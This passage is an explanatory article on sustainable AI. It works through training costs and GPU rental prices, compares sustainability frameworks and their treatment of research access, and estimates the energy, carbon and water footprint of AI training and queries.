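# Sustainable AI and access to AI research: how efficiency widens or narrows participation

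## Computing power, cost and efficiency in AI research

Sustainable AI is a field of research and policy concerned with the environmental, economic and social effects of artificial intelligence, including the electricity and water that data centres consume, the price of building AI systems, and who gains or loses from them. Computing power connects these topics because the chips that draw the electricity also cost money, and a university department that cannot pay for them cannot run certain experiments. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022), a survey of more efficient training methods, raised the concern that AI's heavy reliance on computing would marginalise academics and students, particularly those in emerging economies.

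A model that needs less computing is cheaper to train, so greater efficiency could let more people take part in AI research. But the largest companies can use the same savings to build larger models, and researchers disagree about whether efficiency widens participation or increases the gap between those companies and everyone else. Understanding this disagreement requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

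### Models, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A model may have billions of them. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next token from the ones before it.

Training sets a model's parameters by repeating one step a great many times. Bartoldson and colleagues describe this step in detail. The computer loads a small batch of data and moves it to the chip. A forward pass runs the batch through the model to produce predictions. A backward pass then works in reverse through the model to calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. Finally, the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model, shifts each parameter slightly in a direction that should reduce the error. Inference,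 the use of the finished model, needs only the forward pass and leaves the parameters unchanged.

Nearly all of the computing work in AI consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for drawing images, are good at this because they carry out thousands of small calculations at once. Researchers usually call the total computing work "compute" and measure it either in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. FLOP does not depend on the hardware, but a figure in GPU-hours means little without the name of the chip.

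When a company announces a model, press reports often give the cost of the final training run, which produced the released parameters. Before that run, researchers compare data mixes and try out model designs at small scale. They also search for workable settings, restart crashed runs and test the results. This work needs computing power too, so the whole research programme costs far more than the final run.

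Large-scale experimentation means research that occupies many chips for days or weeks, more than a workstation or a few borrowed GPUs could supply. It includes training one very large model from scratch, as well as training a medium-sized model thirty times with one thing changed each time. Scientific questions often require many such runs because researchers cannot tell from a single run whether a difference between two methods is real or due to chance.

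### What a training run costs

A simple rule gives the approximate compute for training a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and about four in the backward pass. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token. The rule ignores some smaller items, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

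The rule doesn't specify how many tokens a model of a given size should get. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, a review of research on training under tight budgets (Dwyer, 2026), describes work on this question by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. In 2022, they found that many large models had seen too little data for their size, and that a smaller model with more data could beat a larger one at comparable compute. Practitioners usually simplify this to about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

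Training time also depends on the speed of the chip. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a common reference point. Its rated speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision typically used in training. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable working figure. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At the working speed, one H100 finishes in 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours.

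The cost of these hours can be estimated from rental rates. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October 2026. The index covers "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Advertised on-demand rates that week had a provisional median of $3.53, from 36 listings. The two figures come from different data, so the gap between them does not measure the usual discount. The table uses the index because it reflects completed deals; using the advertised median would raise each cost by about 29%.

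| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | about 80 | about $230 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | about 4,100 | about $11,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | about 410,000 | about $1.1 million |

Between the second row and the third, the model becomes ten times as large and the compute a hundred times as large, because the number of tokens also grows tenfold and compute depends on the product of parameters and tokens. A graduate student could pay for the first run out of pocket, and a modest grant would cover the second, but the third costs as much as a large research project.

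The factor of a hundred holds only while the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Dwyer summarises Hoffmann's finding differently, with data growing as the 0.73 power of model size, in which case a model ten times the size would need about 54 times the compute. In Hoffmann's own estimates, data and parameters grow at nearly the same rate, which supports the factor of a hundred. Dwyer warns against treating the exponent as a universal constant. Developers often depart from the ratio on purpose. A company that expects heavy use of a model may train a small one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter run would cost about $110,000.

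A count of GPU-hours also leaves out how many chips a group needs at once. One H100 would need about 47 years for the largest run in the table, while a thousand of them would need 17 days. Even for smaller models, a group with too few chips cannot always make up for it by training for longer, because the number of parameters also determines how much memory training takes up. A common set-up needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters, and a standard H100 has 80 gigabytes. The group must then either spread the model over several chips with fast connections between them or use methods that save memory.

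Experiments multiply these costs because they require many training runs. Suppose a group compares two training methods, with five settings for each and three repetitions of each setting. The thirty runs would cost about $6,900 at 1 billion parameters and about $336,000 at 7 billion. Looking for an effect that may appear only at 70 billion would cost over $33 million, even if the study found no difference between the methods.

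Researchers can avoid the cost of the main training run by starting from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to download, run and alter. GLM and Kimi K2.5, both from Chinese companies, are examples. By the same rule, training an existing 7-billion-parameter model on a further 10 million tokens takes about 18 minutes of H100 time, which costs less than a dollar. However, users inherit the original developer's choices. A researcher who wants to know how the first training run shaped the model will usually also need the training data and intermediate versions, which many developers do not release.

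### How steady the prices are

The dollar figures above will become outdated much faster than the operation counts. SemiAnalysis' composite H100 price fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to the price history the research firm publishes alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Anyone following those prices in 2025 could have expected access to keep getting cheaper on its own.

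Then demand caught up, and in April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. The firm's price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. A Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), gave the trading platform Ornn's H100 rate as $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. (The newer H200 rented for $4.56 and the B200 for $6.75.) The one-month rise in the H100 rate would raise the cost of the 70-billion-parameter run from $1.10 million to $1.34 million. The market seemed to be loosening again by the end of November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Because prices change this quickly, a university that fixes its budget a year ahead can't know how many GPU-hours it will buy.

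Companies that offer models for inference generally charge by the token. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices plunged over 2026 while GPU rents rose, and attributes the drop in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who study finished models by querying them could therefore do more with the same money than a year earlier, while those who rent chips to train models could do less.

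### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues established the best-known ones for language models in 2020. The error in question is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A common form for compute is

L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate the positive constants k and α from the data. In words: each time compute grows by a given factor, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a fixed proportion. If α were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of it. Removing a fifth of what remained would take ten times as much again, a hundred times the original amount. Dwyer stresses this side of the laws: improvement continues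 with scale, but each additional unit of compute buys less of it.

Scaling laws make small experiments more useful. A group can train a series of small models, fit the curve and estimate how a large model would perform before paying to train it. The estimate may be wrong because the constants change with the model's design and data quality, and because a smooth fall in loss does not always mean a smooth improvement in particular skills. Dwyer adds that researchers worked out these laws on large companies' hardware and have done too little to check them on small machines, where most under-resourced groups would want to apply them.

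### Three meanings of efficiency

Energy efficiency is the amount of useful computing done per unit of electricity. Better chips and better cooling raise it. Greater efficiency can raise costs for people who rent computing by the hour. Bartoldson and colleagues note that power consumption can be traded against running time even on fixed hardware, so a run that uses less electricity may take longer and cost more in rent. Using less electricity also does not always mean emitting less carbon dioxide, because emissions also depend on how the local grid generates its power at that hour.

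Algorithmic efficiency is how well a model performs for a given amount of compute. Researchers improve it by changing the training procedure, for instance the choice and order of the data, the structure of the model or the optimiser. Hoffmann rebalanced parameters and tokens to produce a better model with the same number of operations.

Fewer operations do not guarantee a shorter run, however. Bartoldson and colleagues timed an image-recognition model, ResNet-50, on an A100, the predecessor of the H100. Splitting its large calculations into smaller ones cut the operation count significantly but made the model slower. Removing its normalisation steps, which rescale numbers between layers, hardly changed the count but made the model much faster. The bottleneck was moving data in and out of memory, which an operation count leaves out. They found that time and operations do rise together when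 large grids of numbers are multiplied, which is why the 6 × N × D rule works tolerably well for big language models. A small laboratory with an unusual design has to time its runs instead.

Compute efficiency is the amount of model performance obtained per dollar spent on training. It combines algorithmic efficiency with the price of chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts part of the hardware side, the operations per second for each dollar of a chip's purchase price. It excludes electricity and cooling, as well as gains from software and algorithms. Newer hardware can lower the cost of training even when the algorithm stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.65 million for training GPT-3 on an older Google chip, the TPU v3. The same number of operations on H100s at $2.74 an hour would cost about $600,000.

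Researchers use the word "efficiency" loosely. "Compute-efficient" in the title of Bartoldson and colleagues' survey covers savings of time, money, energy and carbon, and Dwyer found no standard definition of "parameter efficiency" in the studies he reviewed. Writers on access can therefore switch from one kind of efficiency to another within an argument. The August rise in H100 rents lowered compute efficiency by about 18% for anyone renting at Ornn's rate, although no chip or algorithm had become worse. When a new chip saves electricity, the owner of the data centre benefits at once, but a group that rents by the hour benefits only if the owner lowers the rent.

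## How the three pillars of sustainability are applied to AI

Frameworks for sustainable AI sort the effects of a change, such as a more efficient chip, into three pillars: the environment, society and the economy. The scheme is older than the debate about AI, and some of its earlier problems remain when it is applied to AI.

### Where the pillars came from

The German word for sustainability, *Nachhaltigkeit*, goes back to Hans Carl von Carlowitz (1645–1714), who used it to mean that foresters should fell no more wood than can grow back. The modern meaning dates from 1987, when a United Nations commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland published *Our Common Future* (the Brundtland report), which defined sustainable development as meeting present needs while leaving future generations able to meet theirs. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023), in *Beware of sustainable AI!*, point out that the commission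 saw growth as part of the solution and hoped for a "new era of economic growth" that would be socially and environmentally sustainable.

In 1987 the economist Edward Barbier described development as the work of biological, economic and social systems in *The Concept of Sustainable Economic Development*. Each system has its own goals, and development is sustainable when a society pursues all of them together and accepts trade-offs between them. Barbier argued that conservation and economic development can reinforce each other, but admitted that the concept was hard to define rigorously. The familiar diagram of three overlapping circles seems to come from this article, though Barbier had developing countries in mind. The pillars themselves have no single inventor. According to Heilinger and colleagues, they emerged gradually, partly from social and ecological critics of the existing economy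 and partly from the UN's wish to reconcile growth with those criticisms.

Participation was an early part of the three-pillar model. According to a summary from Washington State University, Robert Goodland in 1995 defined social sustainability through community participation and a strong civil society, and economic sustainability as keeping capital intact. He was writing about communities rather than about who gets to do research.

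The UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals of 2015 also divide into environmental, social and economic ones, and researchers soon applied them to AI. *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals* (Sætra, 2021) used them to sort AI's good and bad effects. Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues had counted that AI could help to reach 93% of the environmental targets, 82% of the social and 70% of the economic. Heilinger and colleagues object that the count leaves out how progress on one target can block progress on another. If an AI system for protecting biodiversity recommends that people abandon long-inhabited settlements, the net gain may be zero or less.

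### Van Wynsberghe's definition

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe (2021), in *Sustainable AI*, defined the term as a movement to change the entire life cycle of AI products, from the first idea through training and use to governance, "towards greater ecological integrity and social justice". This may be the first academic definition. Its first branch, "AI for sustainability", covers the use of AI to reach a sustainability goal, such as supplying clean energy to more people. Its second, "the sustainability of AI", covers the harms of building and running the AI itself. Van Wynsberghe thought researchers and funders had neglected these harms, and argued that nobody can achieve AI for sustainability without addressing them.

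The definition also takes three tensions from the debate on sustainable development: between innovation and the equitable distribution of resources, between justice within a generation and justice across generations, and between the needs of the environment, society and the economy. Access to research seems to belong under the equitable distribution of resources, although van Wynsberghe's own example concerns electricity. About 600 million people lack a modern supply, while companies use power to train models to play the board game Go.

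Van Wynsberghe writes that the article is "not meant to engage with each of the three pillars", and it focuses on carbon. Much of the evidence comes from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who put the emissions from one language model at over 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. That figure includes an automated search through many model designs, so it does not describe an ordinary training run. Strubell and colleagues were also worried about money, and one of their recommendations was that academics need equitable access to computing resources. Van Wynsberghe mentions this in a footnote.

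The policy proposals also focus on carbon. Companies and public institutions would have to report emissions for all training and tuning, and a "proportionality framework" would help regulators judge whether a task justifies its footprint. Van Wynsberghe suggests that regulators should not permit tuning a large language model for tasks such as recruitment, partly because Strubell and colleagues found tuning more expensive than training. But they were measuring repeated runs to find good settings. "Tuning" can also mean further training of an open-weight model, which can take minutes on one chip. A rule that treated the two alike would fall hardest on groups that can afford only the cheaper one.

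Most later research addressed only the environmental pillar and looked for technical remedies. The literature review *The ethics in sustainable AI* categorized 150 proposed solutions to AI's environmental impact. Of these, 65 were technological, including 47 that concerned software. Only 19 of the publications it covered treated the impact as a problem of ethics or justice.

### Filling in society and the economy

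Van Wynsberghe later returned to the missing pillars with Waelen in *Considering the Social and Economic Sustainability of AI* (2025, *Science and Engineering Ethics*). They argue that the case for counting AI's environmental harms applies equally to its social and economic harms. Philosophers had said that the environmental harms arise throughout AI's life cycle, that users rarely see them, and that they result from choices people could have made differently. Waelen and van Wynsberghe argue that the same is true of harms to the low-paid workers who label training data and mine the minerals for chips.

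They add that the pillars depend on one another. A chip factory that depletes local water damages the environment and deprives residents of drinking water and farmers of income. An assessor who records only the litres used misses most of the harm. Their argument is conceptual, with no new data, and they leave solutions to others. It gives good reason to include these harms, though an assessor would still need a way to compare a tonne of carbon with a lost livelihood.

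Rohde, Wagner and colleagues (2023) had already made a more practical attempt in *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI*. Their SCAIS framework has 19 criteria with 67 indicators. They based it on 112 academic publications and eight existing impact assessments, then tried out its questions with four organisations that develop AI. The framework covers the three pillars and adds a dimension for how an organisation governs its AI projects.

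| Dimension | Criteria | Indicators | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 6 | 11 | contact person for ethical matters; risk monitoring |
| Social | 6 | 23 | measures against discrimination; users' control of their data |
| Ecological | 4 | 22 | use of pre-trained models; carbon footprint; hardware recycling rate |
| Economic | 3 | 11 | accessibility of code and data; fair wages along the life cycle |

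The economic part is thin because Rohde and colleagues found little literature with usable indicators and had to develop many of their own. Concern about market concentration was one of their motives, but none of their indicators measures market share. Instead, the criterion "market diversity and exploitation of innovation potential" covers whether outsiders can obtain the code, data and tools, and whether customers can use several providers at once. Another criterion covers support for small firms and non-profit groups, and whether a system works as accurately for marginal companies as for dominant ones.

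Participation appears twice, as "stakeholder participation" under governance and as "inclusive and participatory design" under the social dimension. Both terms mean that the people a system affects should have a say in its design. A company could do this very well and still be the only organisation able to train such a system.

Waelen and van Wynsberghe find Rohde and colleagues' list too close to older AI ethics, which emphasizes transparency, fairness and privacy for users in rich countries. They think only the items on cultural sensitivity and working conditions address the problems they care about. Their criticism seems fair for the social dimension, but the list has the advantage that a firm can answer most of its questions today. It is much less clear how one would score a firm on colonial patterns in the world economy.

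Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, thought yes-or-no questions captured too little, so their audit uses at least four interviews with a project's organisers and engineers, covering 68 topics and 218 questions. The auditors then rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-step colour scale from green to red. Sharing models and datasets counts towards economic sustainability because it saves resources through reuse and makes the system easier for others to use.

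Software engineers often define the economic pillar differently. De Martino, Lambiase and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, interviewed eight engineers and surveyed 203 practitioners. They define economic sustainability as a system's capacity to stay financially viable and resource-efficient over time, and name return on investment as a common measure. A profitable monopoly could score very well on that definition, but Rohde and colleagues would mark it down if it didn't share its code, data and tools.

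### Equal pillars, nested layers and the doughnut

If the pillars are equal, a large social benefit may make up for some environmental damage. Nested models rule this out by placing the economy inside society and society inside the natural world. The best-known version, by Johan Rockström and Pavan Sukhdev, arranges the UN's Sustainable Development Goals like a wedding cake, with the biosphere as the bottom layer, society in the middle and the economy on top. Züger and colleagues chose it for their audit because people cannot have a society or an economy without a habitable planet. They also draw on planetary boundaries, which are safe limits for nine natural processes such as the climate.

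The economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut" uses those limits in another way. The outer edge of the ring is an ecological ceiling, and the inner edge is a social foundation, the minimum that people need in areas such as health, education and income. A society should stay between the two. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply the doughnut to a hypothetical future with widespread AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. In their scenario, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, and relieves pressure on land, but worsens employment, equality, social cohesion, climate change and water use. They would not add these effects into a total, because each limit has to hold separately and better health care cannot make up for a breach of the climate limit.

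The choice of sustainability model affects how much weight access to research receives. In the wedding cake model, access has the lowest priority if an assessor classes it under "economy", with markets and ownership. If the assessor classes it under "society", with education and equality, it ranks above profit but below carbon. The equal-pillars model avoids this problem, but the assessor must decide every conflict afresh. In the doughnut model, the question is whether there is a minimum level of access that everyone should have, and nobody has yet proposed a minimum for computing power.

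### Objections and replies

Heilinger and colleagues think the three-pillar model's most obvious ambiguity is that it doesn't rank its pillars. It leaves open how much environmental damage a reduction in poverty can justify, and how much environmental or social harm is acceptable for the sake of growth. They call an AI system that is sustainable in only one respect "thinly" sustainable. A "thickly" sustainable system must pass four tests, covering the environmental and social effects of its use and the environmental and social harm caused by making and running it. They include no separate economic test because they see the economy as a means to good lives in a healthy environment.

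This would stop a company from calling a system sustainable based on one good result. It is less helpful to someone choosing between two systems that each fail a different test. Nested models can be used to resolve conflicts between the environment and other goals, but not conflicts between two social goals. Rohde and colleagues think that some of these trade-offs have no technical solution and that societies will have to negotiate them.

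Schütze (2024), in *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, makes the more hostile criticism that the label "sustainable AI" mainly serves those who already profit from AI. Most of the debate treats AI as a neutral tool that needs better engineering. Some authors, including van Wynsberghe, also look at the mines, data centres and labour behind the tool. Schütze thinks even they don't question the belief behind the whole enterprise, that technical progress will solve problems the economic system keeps producing. More efficient AI then gives an impression of progress while the economic system stays the same. Schütze concludes that anyone who wants real climate action should look elsewhere.

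Heilinger and colleagues observe that calling something sustainable makes politicians and the public more likely to accept it, which gives companies a motive to overuse the word. The advocacy group EPIC says that technology leaders and governments already justify further investment in AI by presenting it as a tool for sustainability.

Van Wynsberghe had anticipated part of this in a 2021 article, distinguishing sustaining AI development from developing AI that is compatible with a sustainable society, and insisting that societies can choose not to use AI for a given purpose. Waelen and van Wynsberghe go further, accepting Schütze's argument about ideology and extending it from the environment to labour. Whether the term is worth rescuing remains in dispute. Audits such as the one by Züger and colleagues could expose false claims, but they require several hours of interviews and the project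 owners' agreement, which a company abusing the label could refuse to give.

The two branches also leave out the environmental harm that comes from using AI. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI's environmental effects by whether they come from the AI system itself or from its use, and by whether they are harmful or beneficial. "The sustainability of AI" covers harm from the system itself, while "AI for sustainability" covers benefits from its use. The system itself has hardly any environmental benefits, since every AI system consumes resources. The paper calls the remaining category, harm from use, "AI against sustainability". This includes direct harm, such as when AI helps companies find oil or spread climate misinformation, and indirect harm, such as when AI makes a product cheaper and people consume more of it.

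Oil and gas is the main example. In August 2026 a study by Will and Holly Alpine, both former Microsoft employees, compared what AI could do for fossil fuels with what it could do for clean power. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that across 64 scenarios net emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1–5% of the energy sector's total. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* described the emissions that AI enables in drilling as far more damaging than those of the data centres behind it. Holly Alpine told Axios, in *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026), that most assessments weigh data centres' energy use against the emissions AI might avoid and leave out the emissions it enables. The figures are projections and depend on how quickly each industry adopts AI. If they are roughly right, a company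 could run its data centres on clean power and still fail to address the larger part of its effect on the climate.

The older frameworks do give some attention to how AI is used. Van Wynsberghe's life cycle includes use, and Rohde and colleagues mentioned oil exploration in 2023. One of their ecological criteria covers a system's application, with indicators such as whether it promotes sustainable consumption. An oil company would score poorly on this criterion but could still gain points for efficient training and certified hardware. Kunkel and colleagues want AI companies to report what customers do with their products, and they also call for voluntary industry commitments and more dialogue with researchers and civil society. Their scheme covers only the environment, so it leaves out uses of AI that damage society or the economy.

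### One saving, scored several ways

If a new method trained the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost table with a tenth of the operations, the run would take about 410 H100 GPU-hours instead of 4,100 and cost about $1,100 instead of $11,000. Whether this would make AI more sustainable depends on which pillar an assessor considers and what they measure under it.

| Pillar and measure | Better if | Unchanged or worse if |
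|---|---|---|
| Environment: energy per run | the method needs fewer operations, as here | only the rent of the chips had fallen |
| Environment: total energy | the number of runs grows less than tenfold | it grows more than tenfold |
| Environment: use of the models | groups train models for forest monitoring | oil companies train models for exploration |
| Economy: return on investment (De Martino and colleagues) | the model earns as much as before | cheaper rivals push its price down |
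| Economy: market diversity (Rohde and colleagues) | the inventor publishes the code | the inventor keeps the method secret |
| Society: working conditions (Waelen and van Wynsberghe) | developers spend some of the saving on wages | data workers earn what they did before |

Total energy use depends on how people respond to the new method. A research field that made 1,000 such runs a year with the old method needed 4.1 million GPU-hours. With the new method, it would need half as much for 5,000 runs and twice as much for 20,000. A developer could also keep the same compute budget and train a larger model, which would save no energy. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, ten times the effective compute is enough to train a model about 3.2 times as large.

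Return on investment changes far more. If the finished model brings in $15,000, the developer's return on the training cost rises from 36% to over 1,200%. This return can rise even if nobody outside the company benefits.

A university group with $11,000 could afford one run before and can now afford ten, enough to compare two methods with five repetitions each. None of the 67 indicators of Rohde and colleagues would measure this increase directly. The cost-saving method would score under energy consumption, where efficient training is an indicator, and perhaps under market diversity if the inventor published it.

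The nested model and the doughnut would change the assessment mainly where total energy use rises. At 20,000 runs, an assessor who puts the biosphere first would have to count the extra energy before any benefit to universities. O'Neill and colleagues propose to prevent such increases with caps on data centres' energy or "compute budgets". With a cap at the old total of 4.1 million GPU-hours, the field could do up to 10,000 runs. Someone would have to decide who gets them, and if they went to the highest bidders, universities might gain very little.

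### Where access to research belongs

Access to AI research could fit within van Wynsberghe's framework as part of the tension between innovation and equitable distribution, but the article contains little about it beyond the footnote on Strubell's recommendation. Waelen and van Wynsberghe do not discuss researchers' access to computing. They come closest when they criticise AI development for reflecting a small group of Western companies and call for a more inclusive process. Enabling universities in the global South to train their own models would be one way to make the process more inclusive.

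Rohde and colleagues treat access mostly as an economic matter, with indicators for code, data, tools and support for small organisations. None of these indicators covers computing power. A developer that released all of a model's code and data would receive full marks for openness, even though a laboratory without chips could not use them to train the model. Züger and colleagues similarly emphasise sharing finished models and data, which helps researchers who build on a model more than those who want to study how training shapes it. De Martino and colleagues treat computing costs as a question of whether a project is financially viable, and note that these costs are a heavy burden where resources are limited.

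Kunkel and colleagues do not discuss access because their subject is environmental harm. O'Neill and colleagues address it most directly, but as a question of ownership rather than research policy. They want societies to govern AI as a global commons, with rules for data, energy and compute, and suggest an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They argue that who owns the "means of computation" will matter more as AI becomes more powerful.

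## Energy, carbon and water, and why savings can raise total use

Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 72% concerned energy use or carbon dioxide, while fewer than 5% looked at water. Only 11% looked at indirect changes in how people and institutions behave, such as using AI more because it has become cheaper. A method that halves the energy of each use can still raise total consumption if people use AI more than twice as much as a result.

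### The footprint of one training run

Two multiplications give the main part of a footprint:

energy = chip power × running time × overhead

operating emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Overhead is a multiplier that accounts for energy use in the data centre beyond the AI chips: the rest of the server, the network, the cooling and the losses in power conversion. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. An assessor also adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware and counts water separately.

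The 7-billion-parameter run in the earlier cost table takes about 4,100 hours on an H100, which has a rated power of 700 watts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips and needed 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including overhead. At that rate, a little under half of the electricity reaches the chip. Epoch AI's guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), also puts the chips' share at less than half. Using the Colossus figure as a rough guide, the run needs 4,100 × 1.5 = 6,150 kWh, about as much as an average American household uses in seven months. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because chips don't draw full power all the time.

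Data-centre operators often publish a narrower ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the electricity that goes to computing equipment. A server's ordinary processors, memory and fans count as computing equipment, so multiplying the H100's 700 watts by the PUE leaves out the electricity they use. With a PUE of 1.2, that calculation would give only 3,400 kWh for the same run.

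Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, cite 21.5 gigawatt-hours and 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. That is 0.415 kilograms per kWh, a realistic carbon intensity. The 7-billion-parameter run would emit about 2.6 tonnes at that intensity, and only 0.3 tonnes on a very clean grid at 0.05 kilograms per kWh.

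Manufacturing emissions have to be spread over a chip's working life. Five years of continuous use is 43,800 hours, so this run takes up about 9% of one chip's life. If making the chip and its share of the server released a tonne of carbon dioxide (an illustrative figure), the run would account for about 90 kilograms. For a laboratory whose chips are idle half the time, that figure would double.

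AI uses water to cool data centres, generate electricity and make chips. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026) assumes 1.8 litres per kWh on site, which would mean 11,000 litres for this run. But it also cites estimates of 700,000 litres and 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, which works out to just 0.54 litres per kWh. In 2018, about 75% of data centres' operational water use came from electricity generation. If that is still true, both rates leave out most of the water.

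| Part of the footprint | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4,100 hours × 1.5 kW | 6,150 kWh |
| Operating emissions | 6,150 kWh × 0.415 kg | about 2.6 tonnes |
| Manufacturing emissions | 9% of one assumed tonne | about 0.09 tonnes |
| Cooling water on site | 6,150 kWh × 0.54 to 1.8 litres | 3,300 to 11,000 litres |

A litre of water also matters more where water is scarce. Farid and colleagues weighted each site's water use by local water stress. In their simulation, the worst data centre's weighted water use was 11.8 times that of the best for the same kind of request.

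Published training figures often cover less than this. The 6 × N × D rule implies that training Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens would take about 25 million H100 GPU-hours at the working speed used earlier. The chips alone would use 18 gigawatt-hours, and the total would be 38 with Colossus's overhead. The reported figure of 21.5 is much closer to the chip-only estimate, so it probably covers little besides the chips. Wilson and colleagues point out that it also excludes the energy spent on collecting, cleaning, generating and storing the training data. It omits failed runs and preliminary experiments too. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. A university project with the same ratio would use at least 25,000 kWh to produce its 7-billion-parameter model.

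### Energy per query

Companies disclose less about inference. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, found that the companies' figures seemed to converge on about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) for a typical text query, and criticised the companies for not being very transparent. One of these figures comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Energy Institute, a professional body, scaled Altman's figures up to a billion queries a day and got 124 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 120,000 tonnes of cooling water a year, which works out to 0.34 Wh and a third of a millilitre per query. An older estimate of water use that Farid and colleagues cite, half a litre for 10 to 50 responses, is at least thirty times as high.

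Researchers at Microsoft, a large provider of AI services, modelled electricity use and reached a similar figure. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gave a median of 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. It found that some well-known public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they did not assume large-scale operation, in which a chip handles many users' requests together.

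These numbers go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini apps fell by a factor of 33 within a year, and the carbon emitted by a factor of 44, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that energy use per AI task is falling by at least a factor of ten a year.

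The last four rows of the table cover heavier requests. They come from Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which takes its figures for long inputs from Epoch AI and those for agents from the IEA. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps.

| Request | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical text query | about 0.3 Wh | running the model; companies rarely give full details |
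| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | 0.6 Wh | running the model and a share of its development |
| 7,500 words of input | 2.5 Wh | running the model |
| 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh | running the model |
| Standard agent request | 1.1 Wh | chips only |
| Agent request with reasoning | about 50 Wh | chips only |

With an overhead like that of Colossus, the last figure would exceed 100 Wh. Even that may miss part of the work, because a figure per prompt covers only the start of what an agent does. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an agent may turn one instruction into a long chain of model calls, searches and checks, which also use ordinary processors, storage and networks.

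None of these figures is adjusted for wrong answers. When Farid and colleagues used small models to look for health misinformation, 32% of 3,270 outputs were incorrect. The water used per correct answer was therefore about 1.5 times the water used per answer overall.

### Data-centre demand

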